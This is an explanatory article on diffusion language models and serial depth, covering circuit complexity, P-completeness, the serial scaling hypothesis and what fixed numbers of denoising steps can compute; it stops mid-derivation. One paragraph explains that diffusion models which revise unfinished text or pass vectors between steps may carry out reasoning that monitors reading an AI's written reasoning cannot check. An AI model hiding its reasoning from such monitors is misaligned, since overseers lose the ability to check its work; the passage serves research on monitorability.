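# Limits of fixed-step parallel text generation on inherently sequential problems

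## How diffusion language models generate text, and what serial depth means

A diffusion language model starts from noise and refines it into text over several rounds, changing many words in each round. Most language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right, and condition each token on all the earlier ones. Diffusion could be faster, since a few dozen rounds can replace hundreds of single-token steps. However, some problems consist of a long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and the theory of computation gives reason to doubt that a fixed number of rounds is enough to solve them as the chain grows.

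Diffusion became the standard method for generating images well before it worked on text. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, place the turning point in 2024, when diffusion language models began to match autoregressive ones in quality at small scale. Inception, Google and NVIDIA have since produced commercial or openly released models. None of these models has yet had the size, data and computing power of the leading autoregressive models.

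### From one pass per token to a few passes per canvas

An autoregressive model runs its neural network once per token, so writing $n$ tokens takes $n$ passes. The passes must run in order because each one takes the previously generated tokens as input. For a single user, this wastes hardware. According to *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, Google's guide to its DiffusionGemma model, the chip spends most of each pass loading the network's weights from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. Generating one token for each of 256 users therefore takes nearly the same time as generating one token for one user. A diffusion model uses that idle capacity to process 256 positions of one user's text at once.

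Google calls the block of positions that the model refines together the canvas. In a masked diffusion model, the kind behind most open-source systems, every position on the canvas starts out holding a special mask symbol. In each denoising step, the model makes a pass over the whole canvas and then fills in some of the masks. After $T$ steps, no masks remain. The waiting time depends on $T$, which the developer can choose, and much less on $n$. In fixed-step generation, $T$ stays the same regardless of the size or difficulty of the problem.

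In the training procedure Kuleshov and colleagues describe, developers take ordinary text, draw a masking rate at random between 0 and 1, hide each token with that probability, and train the network to recover the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Varying the rate prepares the network for text at every stage of completion.

### Inside a denoising step

Suppose a canvas has eight positions and the model has four steps to fill it. At the start of the second step, two positions hold words and six hold masks. The network reads all eight, along with the user's prompt. It is normally a transformer, as in autoregressive models, with one change. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), the paper behind the widely studied model LLaDA, drops the causal mask, which prevents each position from using information from positions to its right. The transformer turns each token into a vector of numbers,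 passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and produces a separate probability distribution over the vocabulary for each masked position. A sampler then picks two of the six masked positions, draws a token for each from that position's own distribution, and writes both onto the canvas, leaving the other four positions masked.

In the textbook version the sampler picks positions at random. Working systems usually pick the ones where the network is most confident.

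The third step starts from the new canvas, and the model computes its internal vectors afresh, as *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes. In plain masked diffusion, then, only tokens pass from one step to the next. (Some newer designs, DiffusionGemma among them, hand on vectors as well.)

Write $x^{(t)}$ for the canvas with $t$ steps still to go. Svete and Sabharwal (2025), in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the model's probability of moving from one canvas to the next as a product over positions:

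$$\hat{q}\,(x^{(t-1)} \mid x^{(t)}) \;=\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat{q}\,(x_i^{(t-1)} \mid x^{(t)})$$

Every factor on the right depends on the old canvas, and none depends on what the other positions receive in the same step. The corresponding formula for an autoregressive model is

$$p(x) \;=\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} p\,(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where each factor depends on the tokens that the model has just chosen. The missing dependence is what lets a diffusion model fill many positions at once, and it is also how the model can end up with "she sell", an example from Kuleshov and colleagues, after drawing the two words separately. Because of such clashes, according to *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), many practitioners generate only one token per step. That makes $T$ equal to $n$, and the model then needs as many passes as an autoregressive one.

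### Work and serial depth

Computer scientists measure a computation's work and depth separately. Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, define work as the total number of operations an algorithm performs, and depth as the longest chain of dependencies among those operations. Serial depth is a more explicit name for depth.

Sixteen people can do sixteen unrelated additions at the same time, so the work is 16 and the depth is 1. If each addition instead adds a new number to the previous total, as on a till receipt, the work is still 16 but the depth is also 16, because only one person can work at a time. Blelloch and Maggs give the general rule, Brent's theorem: with $P$ processors, an algorithm of work $W$ and depth $D$ takes on the order of $W/P + D$ steps. Adding processors reduces $W/P$ but not $D$.

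However, a problem can sometimes be solved in fewer sequential steps than the obvious method takes. To find only the grand total of sixteen numbers, one can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, doing eight additions, then four, then two, then one. This takes fifteen additions, the same as the running total, but the depth is 4 instead of 15. Addition permits this regrouping, but some other operations seem not to. One candidate is repeated squaring, which means squaring a number, dividing by a fixed modulus, keeping the remainder and squaring again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes it among the tasks conjectured to need serial computation. This remains a conjecture because the claim that no practical regrouping exists usually rests on unproved beliefs about complexity classes.

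In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use Sudoku to illustrate the distinction between total computation and serial depth. A pile of easy puzzles may require as much total computation as a single hard one. In the easy puzzles, a solver can fill many blanks independently, so extra processors help, while in the hard puzzle the blanks depend on one another. The example is only an illustration, because a nine-by-nine grid has a fixed size and the theory concerns problems that grow. The researchers also object, fairly, that machine-learning papers commonly report computation as a single number, which does not distinguish work that can run in parallel from work that must run in sequence.

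### How deep one pass is, and how chain of thought adds depth

A transformer layer processes all positions at once, but each layer must wait for the previous one to finish. The depth of a pass therefore depends on the number of layers and hardly at all on the length of the text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this precise by counting elementary operations instead of layers, since it is unclear whether a normalisation step, for example, counts as a separate layer. For a network with $L$ layers and vectors of width $d$ reading $n$ tokens, they find a depth of order $L(\log n + \log d)$. The logarithms come from sums arranged as trees, like the one above.

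For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, their formula gives at most $4370 + 8\log_2 n$ operations in sequence. At the longest text the model accepts, 32,768 tokens, the limit is 4,490, and the length of the text accounts for only 120 of those operations. These figures are upper bounds on the longest chain of operations the architecture allows, and a trained model may use a much shorter one.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied a similar measure to openly released models in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They found that serial depth mostly follows layer count and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

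Autoregressive models can get past the $L$-layer limit of a single pass by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text produced before the answer, such as the partial results of a long calculation. Once the model has written a token, the next pass reads it at the first layer. A result that took all $L$ layers to compute can therefore be used as an input, and the model has another $L$ layers in which to build on it. After $k$ intermediate tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps can run through $(k+1)L$ layers. Each token carries little information, about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000, so the model has to break its calculation into pieces that fit in one token or spread a result over several.

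Li and colleagues tested this on transformers trained on synthetic data. One task, modular addition, is easy to parallelize. A single layer without chain of thought was enough for its simplest version, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The other tasks were repeated squaring, composing a sequence of permutations, and evaluating a logical circuit. On these, transformers that had to answer directly either needed a great many layers or failed altogether, while those using a chain of thought succeeded once they had more than a small minimum number of layers. The networks were small and the problems artificial, but the experiment isolates the cause well because the same kind of network fails or succeeds depending on whether it generates intermediate steps.

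The length of the chain of thought also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a chain adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length. An autoregressive model that must answer immediately, or after a fixed number of words, has a fixed limit on its serial depth, as a fixed-step diffusion model does.

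### When the chain outgrows the steps

The same arithmetic applies to a canvas. Tokens written in one denoising step enter the next at the bottom layer, so $T$ steps allow a chain through at most $TL$ layers. For example, an autoregressive model with 32 layers makes 256 passes to generate 256 tokens, so its chain can run through 8,192 layers. A diffusion model with the same number of layers that fills 256 positions in 16 steps is limited to 512, a sixteenth as many. It also does sixteen times as much work, because it processes all 256 positions at every step, while an autoregressive model that stores its earlier results processes each position once.

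Doing extra work to finish sooner is often worthwhile. Svete and Sabharwal give an example of a mathematical expression whose parts do not depend on one another. Evaluating the parts in parallel takes three steps, while writing out one item at a time takes eleven. The extra work runs on hardware that would otherwise be idle, and the user gets the answer sooner.

If $T$ stays at 16 while the problem grows, say from a hundred rounds of repeated squaring to a million, and no shortcut exists, the problem will eventually require more sequential steps than 16 passes can perform. Adding layers to the network only raises the problem size at which this happens.

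The model may fill its canvas after sixteen steps, perhaps with fluent text, but give the wrong answer. Developers can avoid this by letting the number of denoising steps grow with the problem, but this sacrifices the speed that made diffusion attractive. Alternatively, the model can write partial results that later passes read and extend, much as an autoregressive model does in a chain of thought. This intermediate text adds serial depth only if the model writes it over successive passes. A page of working filled in during a single step has only the depth of that step. A real system may combine longer text with more steps and still fail on the hardest cases.

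How a diffusion language model regains serial depth matters to people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a standard transformer can do long serial computation only through the text it writes. A diffusion model that regains depth by writing out ordinary steps gives those readers something to check, but one that repeatedly revises unfinished text, or passes vectors from one denoising step to the next, may not.

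## Which problems are inherently sequential

A fixed number of denoising steps becomes insufficient as a problem grows only if the problem has no parallel shortcut, and shortcuts are easy to miss. Sorting can be done in parallel, even though it seems to require one comparison after another. A machine with a processor for every pair of items can make all the comparisons at once, count how many others each item exceeds, and move every item straight to its place. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995), a standard textbook, uses this example to show that $n^2$ processors can sort $n$ items in time that grows only with $\log n$. Complexity theorists have looked for a way to tell problems like sorting from those whose steps must be done in order.

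### Circuits and complexity classes

Theorists often model parallel computation with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which takes some bits as input and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth, which corresponds to serial depth, is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$. The complexity classes describe how fast size and depth grow with $n$.

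| Class | Which problems belong to it | Example | Is it smaller than the next class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Those that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates | Adding two binary numbers | Yes (proved) |
| TC0 | The same, with majority gates added | Deciding whether the number of ones is odd | Conjectured |
| NC | Those that circuits of polynomial size can solve in polylogarithmic depth, meaning at most some fixed power of $\log n$ | Composing a long list of permutations | Conjectured |
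| P | Those that an ordinary sequential computer can solve in polynomial time | Evaluating a circuit | |

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. In AC0 and TC0 a gate may read any number of inputs. NC is the usual formal meaning of "parallelisable", and an inherently sequential problem is one that lies in P but not in NC. (Liu and colleagues write TC for the class that most textbooks call NC, and "serial" for "sequential".)

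Without the limit to polynomial size, depth would hardly matter, because a circuit two or three levels deep can solve any problem by listing every input for which the answer is yes. For inputs of 100 bits, that list could have about $10^{30}$ entries. The definitions also need to limit the work of designing the circuit, since a small, shallow circuit might take exponential time to find. Liu and colleagues therefore require that a machine with very little memory, of order $\log n$, be able to write out the circuit.

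Parity, the table's example for TC0, is the problem of deciding whether the number of ones in the input is odd. The proof that AC0 and TC0 differ rests on it. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, and in the early 1980s researchers proved that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute parity only if their size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. Majority gates make parity easy. Padding a majority gate with constant inputs makes it test whether at least k inputs are 1, for any chosen k. A row of these gates, one for each k, counts the ones, and a few more levels decide whether the count is odd.

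Beyond this point there are few proofs. Nobody has proved even that TC0 is smaller than P, and Greenlaw and colleagues say they know of no problem proven to be inherently sequential. On their paper's companion website, Liu and colleagues likewise describe the separation of NC from P as a belief, like the belief that P differs from NP.

There are good grounds for believing that NC does not equal P. According to Greenlaw and colleagues, the best general methods for speeding up an arbitrary sequential computation of $T$ steps reduce it only to about $T/\log T$ or $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, depending on the kind of parallel machine, and even that takes an exponential number of processors. Much faster simulations exist, but only for restricted machines, such as those with very little memory. If NC equalled P, any circuit could be evaluated using very little memory. The obvious way to save memory is to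 discard some gate values and recompute them later, but researchers have proved that for some circuits every strategy of this kind needs a great deal of memory. These results do not rule out a cleverer method.

### The circuit value problem

The circuit value problem is to find a circuit's output, given a description of the circuit and its input bits. A sequential computer does this easily by evaluating each gate after the gates that feed into it. Skipping ahead is much harder, since a gate near the output may depend on all the gates before it.

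The problem is P-complete, meaning that it belongs to P and that a highly parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. The translation has to be parallel because otherwise it could do the sequential work itself. A fast parallel algorithm for any one P-complete problem would therefore give fast parallel algorithms for all of P, and NC would equal P. P-completeness is the strongest evidence now available that a problem is inherently sequential, but it is not proof.

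Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that circuit value is P-complete. As Greenlaw and colleagues present it, the proof starts from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a sequential computer, which reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. A run of $t$ steps can be laid out as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each tape cell. Each cell's state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours a moment earlier. A small circuit can compute this dependence, and copying the circuit into each of the roughly $t^2$ places in the grid reproduces the entire run. Since the copies are all alike, a parallel machine can lay them out quickly. Evaluating the finished circuit gives the Turing machine's answer.

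The circuit value problem is the model case because each step is trivial and all the difficulty lies in how the steps depend on one another. Liu and colleagues draw from it the rule of thumb that a problem is probably inherently sequential if it looks like a long graph of simple operations, each using the results of earlier ones.

How well a circuit can be evaluated in parallel depends partly on the shape of its graph. If each gate feeds only one other gate, the circuit is a tree, also called a formula. A parallel machine can evaluate a formula in logarithmic depth by cutting the tree into parts, working on them at the same time and combining the results. This method is harder to apply to general circuits because they can use the same intermediate result in many places.

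### A chain with a shortcut and a chain without one

Suppose a table assigns each number from 1 to 1,000 another number in the same range. You look up the entry for 7, then the entry for the result, and so on for 1,024 lookups. Each lookup depends on the previous result, so the task seems to need 1,024 sequential steps.

It takes about ten. Write $f$ for the table. In the first round, 1,000 processors each take one number and look up the entry of its entry, which produces a new table, $f^2$, that jumps two steps at once. Composing the new table with itself gives a four-step table, and so on:

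$$f^2 = f \circ f, \qquad f^4 = f^2 \circ f^2, \qquad \dots, \qquad f^{1024} = f^{512} \circ f^{512}$$

Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, the tenth round produces a table of 1,024-step jumps, and one last lookup finds where 7 ends up. The ten rounds use 10,000 lookups, so the machine does about ten times as much work but finishes in roughly a hundredth of the time.

The method also works if the table changes from step to step. A computer can compose 1,024 different tables in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, just as it can add numbers in a tree. Greenlaw and colleagues give a general version for finite-state machines, which read an input one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. The computer can start on the second half of the input before finishing the first, because there are few enough possible states at the midpoint to try them all.

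The number of rounds still grows with the list. Doubling the list's length adds one round, and for some tables this slow growth seems unavoidable. Liu and colleagues give the example of composing permutations of five objects, which constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot do if a standard conjecture holds. They call such a problem serial in a weaker, logarithmic sense. A problem can therefore be parallelisable in the formal sense and still eventually need more steps than a fixed-step model has, though only at much longer input lengths than an inherently sequential problem would.

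Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every tick, a fixed table of eight entries gives each cell a new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. The problem is to predict a particular cell after $t$ ticks. This too applies one small table over and over, but composing the table with itself quickly becomes impractical. After two ticks a cell's value depends on five starting cells, so the two-tick table has $2^5 = 32$ entries. The four-tick table has $2^9 = 512$, and a table for 1,024 ticks would have $2^{2049}$, far more than any computer could store. Composing tables is also impractical for repeated squaring, because a table of all the remainders for a 300-digit modulus would have around $10^{300}$ entries.

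An enormous table does not rule out another shortcut. In Rule 90, a close relative of Rule 110, a cell's new value is 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. After 1,024 ticks on a long enough row, a cell is 1 exactly when the starting values 1,024 places to its left and right differ, so anyone can find its value without simulating the ticks in between.

Nobody knows a comparable formula for Rule 110, and there is strong reason to doubt that one exists. Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting $t$ steps of the automaton is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. Their proof shows that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine in polynomial time. Liu and colleagues argue from the fact that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, but their argument also needs this polynomial bound, because we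 could conclude little about problems in P if the simulation took exponentially many steps.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues believe that many tasks in machine learning resemble Rule 110 more than they resemble the lookup table. Their serial scaling hypothesis, which Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is that adding parallel computation is not enough for many important problems in reasoning, decision making and the modelling of dynamic systems, and that progress on them requires more serial computation. In its formal version, they name four problems as inherently sequential: the evolution of cellular automata, many-body mechanics, sequential decision problems, and mathematical question answering. (The same paper contains a theorem on diffusion models, which has further conditions of its own.)

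The support for these four is uneven. There are P-completeness proofs for cellular automata. For many-body mechanics, Liu and colleagues rely on a 1982 design by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli in which billiard balls can carry out any computation by colliding with one another and with walls. They limit the claim to predictions of finite precision, because unlimited precision makes the problem even harder. Their website gives a simpler example. A formula gives the position of a single ball in a box after any length of time, but with five balls every collision changes the later ones, so one has to simulate them in order. However, the billiard-ball computer depends on a careful arrangement of balls and walls, so it does not follow that five balls in an empty box are just as hard to predict.

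Liu and colleagues prove their own theorem about sequential decisions. In their environment, an agent sees two circuits, chooses one, and selects gates in it. If every selected gate outputs 1, the agent earns a reward equal to the depth of the deepest selected gate. One circuit is a chain of known depth, so the choice made by an agent that chooses well shows whether the deepest gate that outputs 1 in the other circuit is deeper than the chain. Offering the agent chains of many different lengths in parallel could therefore give an estimate of that gate's depth.

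Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis showed in 1988 that estimating this depth to within any constant factor is P-complete, so if NC differs from P, no parallel decision rule can be reliably close to optimal in these environments. However, the environments were constructed only for the proof, and Liu and colleagues only conjecture that reinforcement learning often involves the same difficulty.

Some of the evidence is experimental. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck found that, on competition mathematics, one long chain of reasoning consistently did better than a majority vote over several short ones that used the same number of tokens in total. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, another group found that accuracy kept rising with longer reasoning until the model reached its length limit, while the benefit of voting levelled off. In a simulated task of controlling a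 humanoid body, a network with eight layers of width 256 outperformed one with four layers of width 4,096, even though the wider network had far more weights.

Limited serial depth would explain these results, but other explanations are possible. Majority voting is a weak use of parallel computation because the separate attempts never share partial results, so a better parallel method might succeed where it fails. A longer chain also gives a model the chance to correct mistakes, and deeper networks may learn more easily from the same training. Liu and colleagues describe the support for their hypothesis as theoretical and circumstantial, and call for experiments that measure how much serial computation real tasks need.

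### From theorems to real tasks

P-completeness is a worst-case property, so the instances of a problem that people care about may be much easier than the problem in general. Greenlaw and colleagues give the example of maximum flow, the problem of finding how much can pass through a network of pipes of limited capacity. The general problem is P-complete, but it has a highly parallel solution when every capacity is 0 or 1.

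A slightly different answer may also be easier to find. Liu and colleagues point out that predicting the position of every particle in a room is a sequential problem, while predicting the temperature and pressure is not. Sometimes accepting any correct answer is enough to make a problem easier. Greenlaw and colleagues describe this for maximal paths, which are paths through a graph that cannot be extended. Finding the alphabetically first one is P-complete, but a fast randomised parallel algorithm can find some maximal path. Text generation often resembles the easier version, because a user who asks for a proof or a program will usually accept any that works.

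The classes also describe how the required computation grows with input size, so one cannot tell from a problem's class whether sixteen denoising steps will be enough for a particular instance. Consider a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 levels of 1,000 gates each. Evaluating such square circuits is P-complete, and theorists therefore classify the problem as not parallelisable, yet a machine with 1,000 processors can solve it in roughly 1,000 rounds instead of a million by working through one level at a time. An algorithm whose depth grows as $(\log_2 n)^3$ counts as highly parallel, but it also needs about 1,000 rounds for an input of 1,000 bits.

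Sudoku, the paper's opening example, does not fit the hypothesis well. Liu and colleagues claim that no algorithm can shortcut a hard puzzle, but the theory does not apply to a grid of fixed size. Sudoku is NP-complete if the grid can grow to 16 by 16, 25 by 25 and beyond. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and most theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve any of them.

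The obstacle in such problems is mainly the amount of work, not the order in which it must happen. With exponentially many processors, one could check every way of filling the grid in parallel, in a few rounds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their hypothesis, writing that for problems beyond P, the exponential amount of computation may matter more than serial depth. A better illustration would have been puzzles of increasing size that a solver can finish by forced moves alone, each revealing the next.

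Mathematical question answering has the weakest support of the four problems on the list. Liu and colleagues observe that one can draw the solution to a grade-school word problem, such as those in the GSM8K benchmark, as a graph in which each quantity depends on earlier ones. Working through the graph resembles the arithmetic version of circuit value, which is P-complete. However, the resemblance shows only that circuit evaluation is general enough to include these word problems. To show that word problems are equally hard, one would have to express every circuit as a word problem. That may well be possible if word problems can be arbitrarily long and reuse quantities freely, but schoolbook problems are not like this.

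Many of them are closer to formulas, where each intermediate result is used once (so that the graph is a tree) and logarithmic depth is enough. Even a long chain of additions and multiplications by known numbers has a shortcut. Each step in such a chain turns $x$ into $ax + b$, and two steps in a row give

$$a'(ax + b) + b' = (a'a)\,x + (a'b + b')$$

which has the same form as a single step. A machine can therefore combine the steps in pairs, and a chain of 1,024 collapses in ten rounds, exactly as the lookup table did. Reusing quantities can defeat the conversion to a formula. If each result enters the next calculation in two places, writing everything out as a formula doubles its length at every step, and after thirty steps it contains more than a billion copies of the starting quantity.

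However, real grade-school problems take only a few steps, so a model that gets one wrong does not necessarily lack depth. Liu and colleagues expect competition mathematics to be sequential too, and there even finding the right approach is hard. But finding an approach is a kind of search and, as with Sudoku, the difficulty may come more from the number of possibilities than from the length of any one chain of steps.

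Liu and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They write that their arguments apply only to the general case, that typical instances may allow parallel solutions, and that a parallel approximation may be accurate enough in practice. On their website, they also address the objection that machine learning largely consists of finding shortcuts. They agree, but reply that shortcuts can't solve the whole task, and that the part left over determines how much serial computation to use. This reply is fair, but it leaves open how large that part is in any particular task. They suggest measuring this by testing models with different proportions of serial and parallel computation on real tasks. For a diffusion language model, one could vary the number of denoising steps separately from the width of the network.

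## What a given number of denoising steps can compute

For masked diffusion models, complexity classes correspond quite directly to numbers of denoising steps. Svete and Sabharwal (ICLR 2026) worked out which problems such a model can solve when the number of steps stays constant, grows slowly with the input, or grows quickly. They count canvas size separately because a model can run out of room for partial results as well as steps.

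### An idealised diffusion model

The model receives an input of $N$ symbols followed by a canvas of $P$ masks. In each of $T$ steps, a planner reads the input and canvas and marks the positions to write, and a predictor chooses a symbol for each of them. All the marked positions change at once. After $T$ steps, the last position on the canvas holds the yes-or-no answer. The planner and predictor are both transformers with a fixed number of layers, so neither can do a long serial computation within one step. $T$ and $P$ may both grow with $N$.

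The planner replaces the textbook sampler's random choice of positions. With random choice, extra steps would add no computing power if predictions were perfect. The planner can also mark positions that already hold a symbol and have the predictor replace them. Standard masked diffusion does not allow this, but Svete and Sabharwal prove that a standard model can do the same job on a canvas $T$ times as large by writing each new version into a fresh stretch of masks.

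This scheme also covers samplers that fill the positions where the network is most confident. A single transformer can play both roles by giving very low scores to every symbol at the positions the planner rejects, so the sampler skips them.

### Sixteen bits in four steps

Parity (whether the number of ones is odd) shows how such a model computes. With the input bits 1011 0010 1110 0101 and a canvas of 15 cells, the planner marks cells 1 to 8 in the first step, and the predictor writes into each the parity of one pair of input bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Every later step does the same with pairs of results from the step before.

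| Step | Cells filled | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 12 | 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 13 and 14 | 0 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 |

The 1 in cell 15 is correct, since the input contains nine ones. The model can choose the new symbols independently of one another here without losing accuracy, because the old canvas fully determines each one.

Doubling the input adds one step, so a million bits take 20 steps on a canvas of about a million cells. If each cell combined four values instead of two, a million bits would take ten steps, but the number of steps would still grow with $\log N$.

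*Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2025) proves that a masked diffusion model can reproduce any circuit using one cell of the canvas per gate and one step per layer of gates. If the model can overwrite cells, it needs only as many as there are gates in the widest layer, plus a few to count the layers. A circuit of a million gates in 1,000 layers of 1,000 takes about 1,000 steps either way, but overwriting reduces the canvas from a million cells to 1,010.

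### From steps to complexity classes

To find out exactly what $T$ steps can compute, Svete and Sabharwal compare their model with a padded looped transformer, which adds blank symbols to its input as extra positions to compute in, then runs the same block of layers over everything $T$ times. The loops correspond to denoising steps and the blanks to masks. (*Looped Diffusion Language Models (2026)* uses the same parallel to design a working system, treating masked positions as workspace.) The main difference is that a looped transformer carries whole vectors from one round to the next, while masked diffusion carries only tokens. A diffusion model can compensate by writing the vectors onto its canvas, one entry per cell. In this analysis the vectors have a length of order $\log N$, enough to tell $N$ positions apart, so the canvas grows only by that factor. Conversely, a looped transformer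 can simulate the diffusion model with no extra rounds or space, provided it receives random numbers for the sampling. Results about either model therefore carry over to the other, and several already existed. For example, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had determined the power of looped models whose numerical precision grows with the input in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025).

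The results below assume a canvas of polynomial size. AC$^d$ is defined like AC0, except that circuit depth may grow as $(\log N)^d$.

| Denoising steps | Problems the model can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | AC0 | Adding two binary numbers |
| Of order $(\log N)^d$ | AC$^d$ | Parity, with $d = 1$ |
| Any fixed power of $\log N$ | NC | Every parallelisable problem |
| Polynomial in $N$ | P | Evaluating a circuit |

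The upper limits in the first three rows follow from stacking denoising steps. Each step amounts to a constant-depth circuit, so $T$ steps amount to a circuit with depth proportional to $T$. If $T$ is constant, whether 4 or 400, the depth is also constant, and such circuits cannot compute parity at polynomial size.

To show that the model can reach these limits, one has to make it evaluate circuits. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) does this for looped transformers. In each round, the transformer finds the gates whose inputs are ready, evaluates them all and passes on the results. This takes a number of rounds proportional to the circuit's depth, plus about $\log N$ rounds to prepare the circuit's description. Svete and Sabharwal's paper had relied on an earlier manuscript for this part of the argument.

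The last row comes from a comparison with autoregressive models, which can imitate a diffusion model by writing out every version of the canvas in turn. If $T$ and $P$ are polynomial, so is the length of that text, and chains of thought of polynomial length cannot solve anything outside the complexity class P. Svete and Sabharwal state only this upper limit, but their results imply that diffusion reaches it, because polynomially long chains of thought can solve everything in P and a diffusion model can imitate them.

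The table assumes that the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Such a network has trouble counting because it cannot hold an exact total of, for example, a million ones in a single number. Svete and colleagues show that if precision grows with $\log N$, the first row becomes TC$^0$, so a constant number of steps is enough for parity. The second row becomes TC$^d$, which adds majority gates to AC$^d$. The third row remains NC, so the boundary between parallelisable and inherently sequential problems is the same at either precision. The boundary also does not depend on the width of the vectors or the type of attention, as long as the network has enough bits per position to tell the positions apart.

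### What follows for P-complete problems

If NC differs from P, a model whose number of steps grows as a fixed power of $\log N$ cannot solve any P-complete problem, even with an ideal planner and a canvas of any polynomial size. Besides circuit value, the P-complete problems that Svete and Sabharwal list include linear programming, Horn satisfiability (a restricted form of logical satisfiability), and deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string.

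*On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that masked diffusion needs only about $(\log N)^2$ steps to recognise languages such as correctly nested brackets. This is consistent with the grammar example because the result applies to a grammar fixed in advance, where only the string varies. The problem becomes P-complete when the grammar is part of the input and can grow with it.

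Masked diffusion can solve some instances of P-complete problems in far fewer steps than one per operation, so Svete and Sabharwal's conclusion that these problems do not benefit from its parallelism is too strong. The theorem rules out only polylogarithmic numbers of steps. The circuit with 1,000 levels, an instance of a P-complete problem, takes diffusion about 1,000 steps, while an autoregressive model that writes down one gate at a time needs a million.

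Canvas size also limits what the model can compute. In standard masked diffusion, each position receives a symbol only once, so a canvas with $S$ positions allows at most $S$ useful steps. Each step takes on the order of $S^2$ operations because every position attends to every other. Yang and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot solve problems that need much more than $S^3$ sequential operations. For problems believed to need exponential time, such as general Sudoku, the canvas would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

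### Where diffusion needs fewer passes than chain of thought

The parity method extends to all regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise. The parity machine has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". In the general version, each cell holds a small table for one stretch of the input. For each state the machine might be in at the start of the stretch, the table gives the state it would be in at the end. Neighbouring tables are composed in pairs, like the lookup tables described earlier. Because the number of possible tables depends on the machine and not on the length of the string, Svete and Sabharwal can prove that about $\log N$ steps and $N$ cells are enough.

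An autoregressive model can also recognise any regular language by writing down the machine's state after every symbol, which takes about $N$ tokens. For a million bits, that means a million passes instead of 20. A short chain of thought, such as one of 20 tokens, adds almost nothing to what a shallow circuit can do. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible chains. A shallow circuit can examine all of them at once, check every token against the ones before it, and keep the only chain that the model could have written. Checking every possibility doesn't work for 20 denoising steps, because a canvas of a million binary cells has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents.

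Svete and Sabharwal express this as a formal separation. Chains of thought of length $\log N$ stay within TC0, but some regular languages are as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems solvable by logarithmic-depth circuits whose gates have at most two inputs. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as most theorists believe, diffusion can solve problems in $\log N$ steps that chain of thought cannot solve with $\log N$ tokens. At fixed precision, which the diffusion model here uses, the separation holds without that assumption, because Li and colleagues proved that such short chains then stay within AC0, which does not contain parity.

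The advantage comes from writing many tokens per step, not from the freedom to write them in any order. Yang and colleagues compared a diffusion model that writes one token per step in any order with a similar model that must write from left to right. The left-to-right model can reproduce the other's computation with a few extra layers and a canvas longer by a constant factor, because it can record each token's intended position next to the token.

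A diffusion model can use fewer passes than an autoregressive model and still do more work. For a million bits, it processes the input and the canvas 20 times, which is about 20 times the work of an autoregressive model that caches its earlier results. Jiang and colleagues point out that diffusion saves time only on hardware that can process enough positions in parallel, and that otherwise it may be slower.

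### The price of imitating a chain of thought

On an inherently sequential problem, a diffusion model can fall back on unmasking one token at a time. Svete and Sabharwal prove that it can imitate a chain of thought of $T$ tokens in $T$ steps, on a canvas of size

$$P = T + (N + T)^2$$

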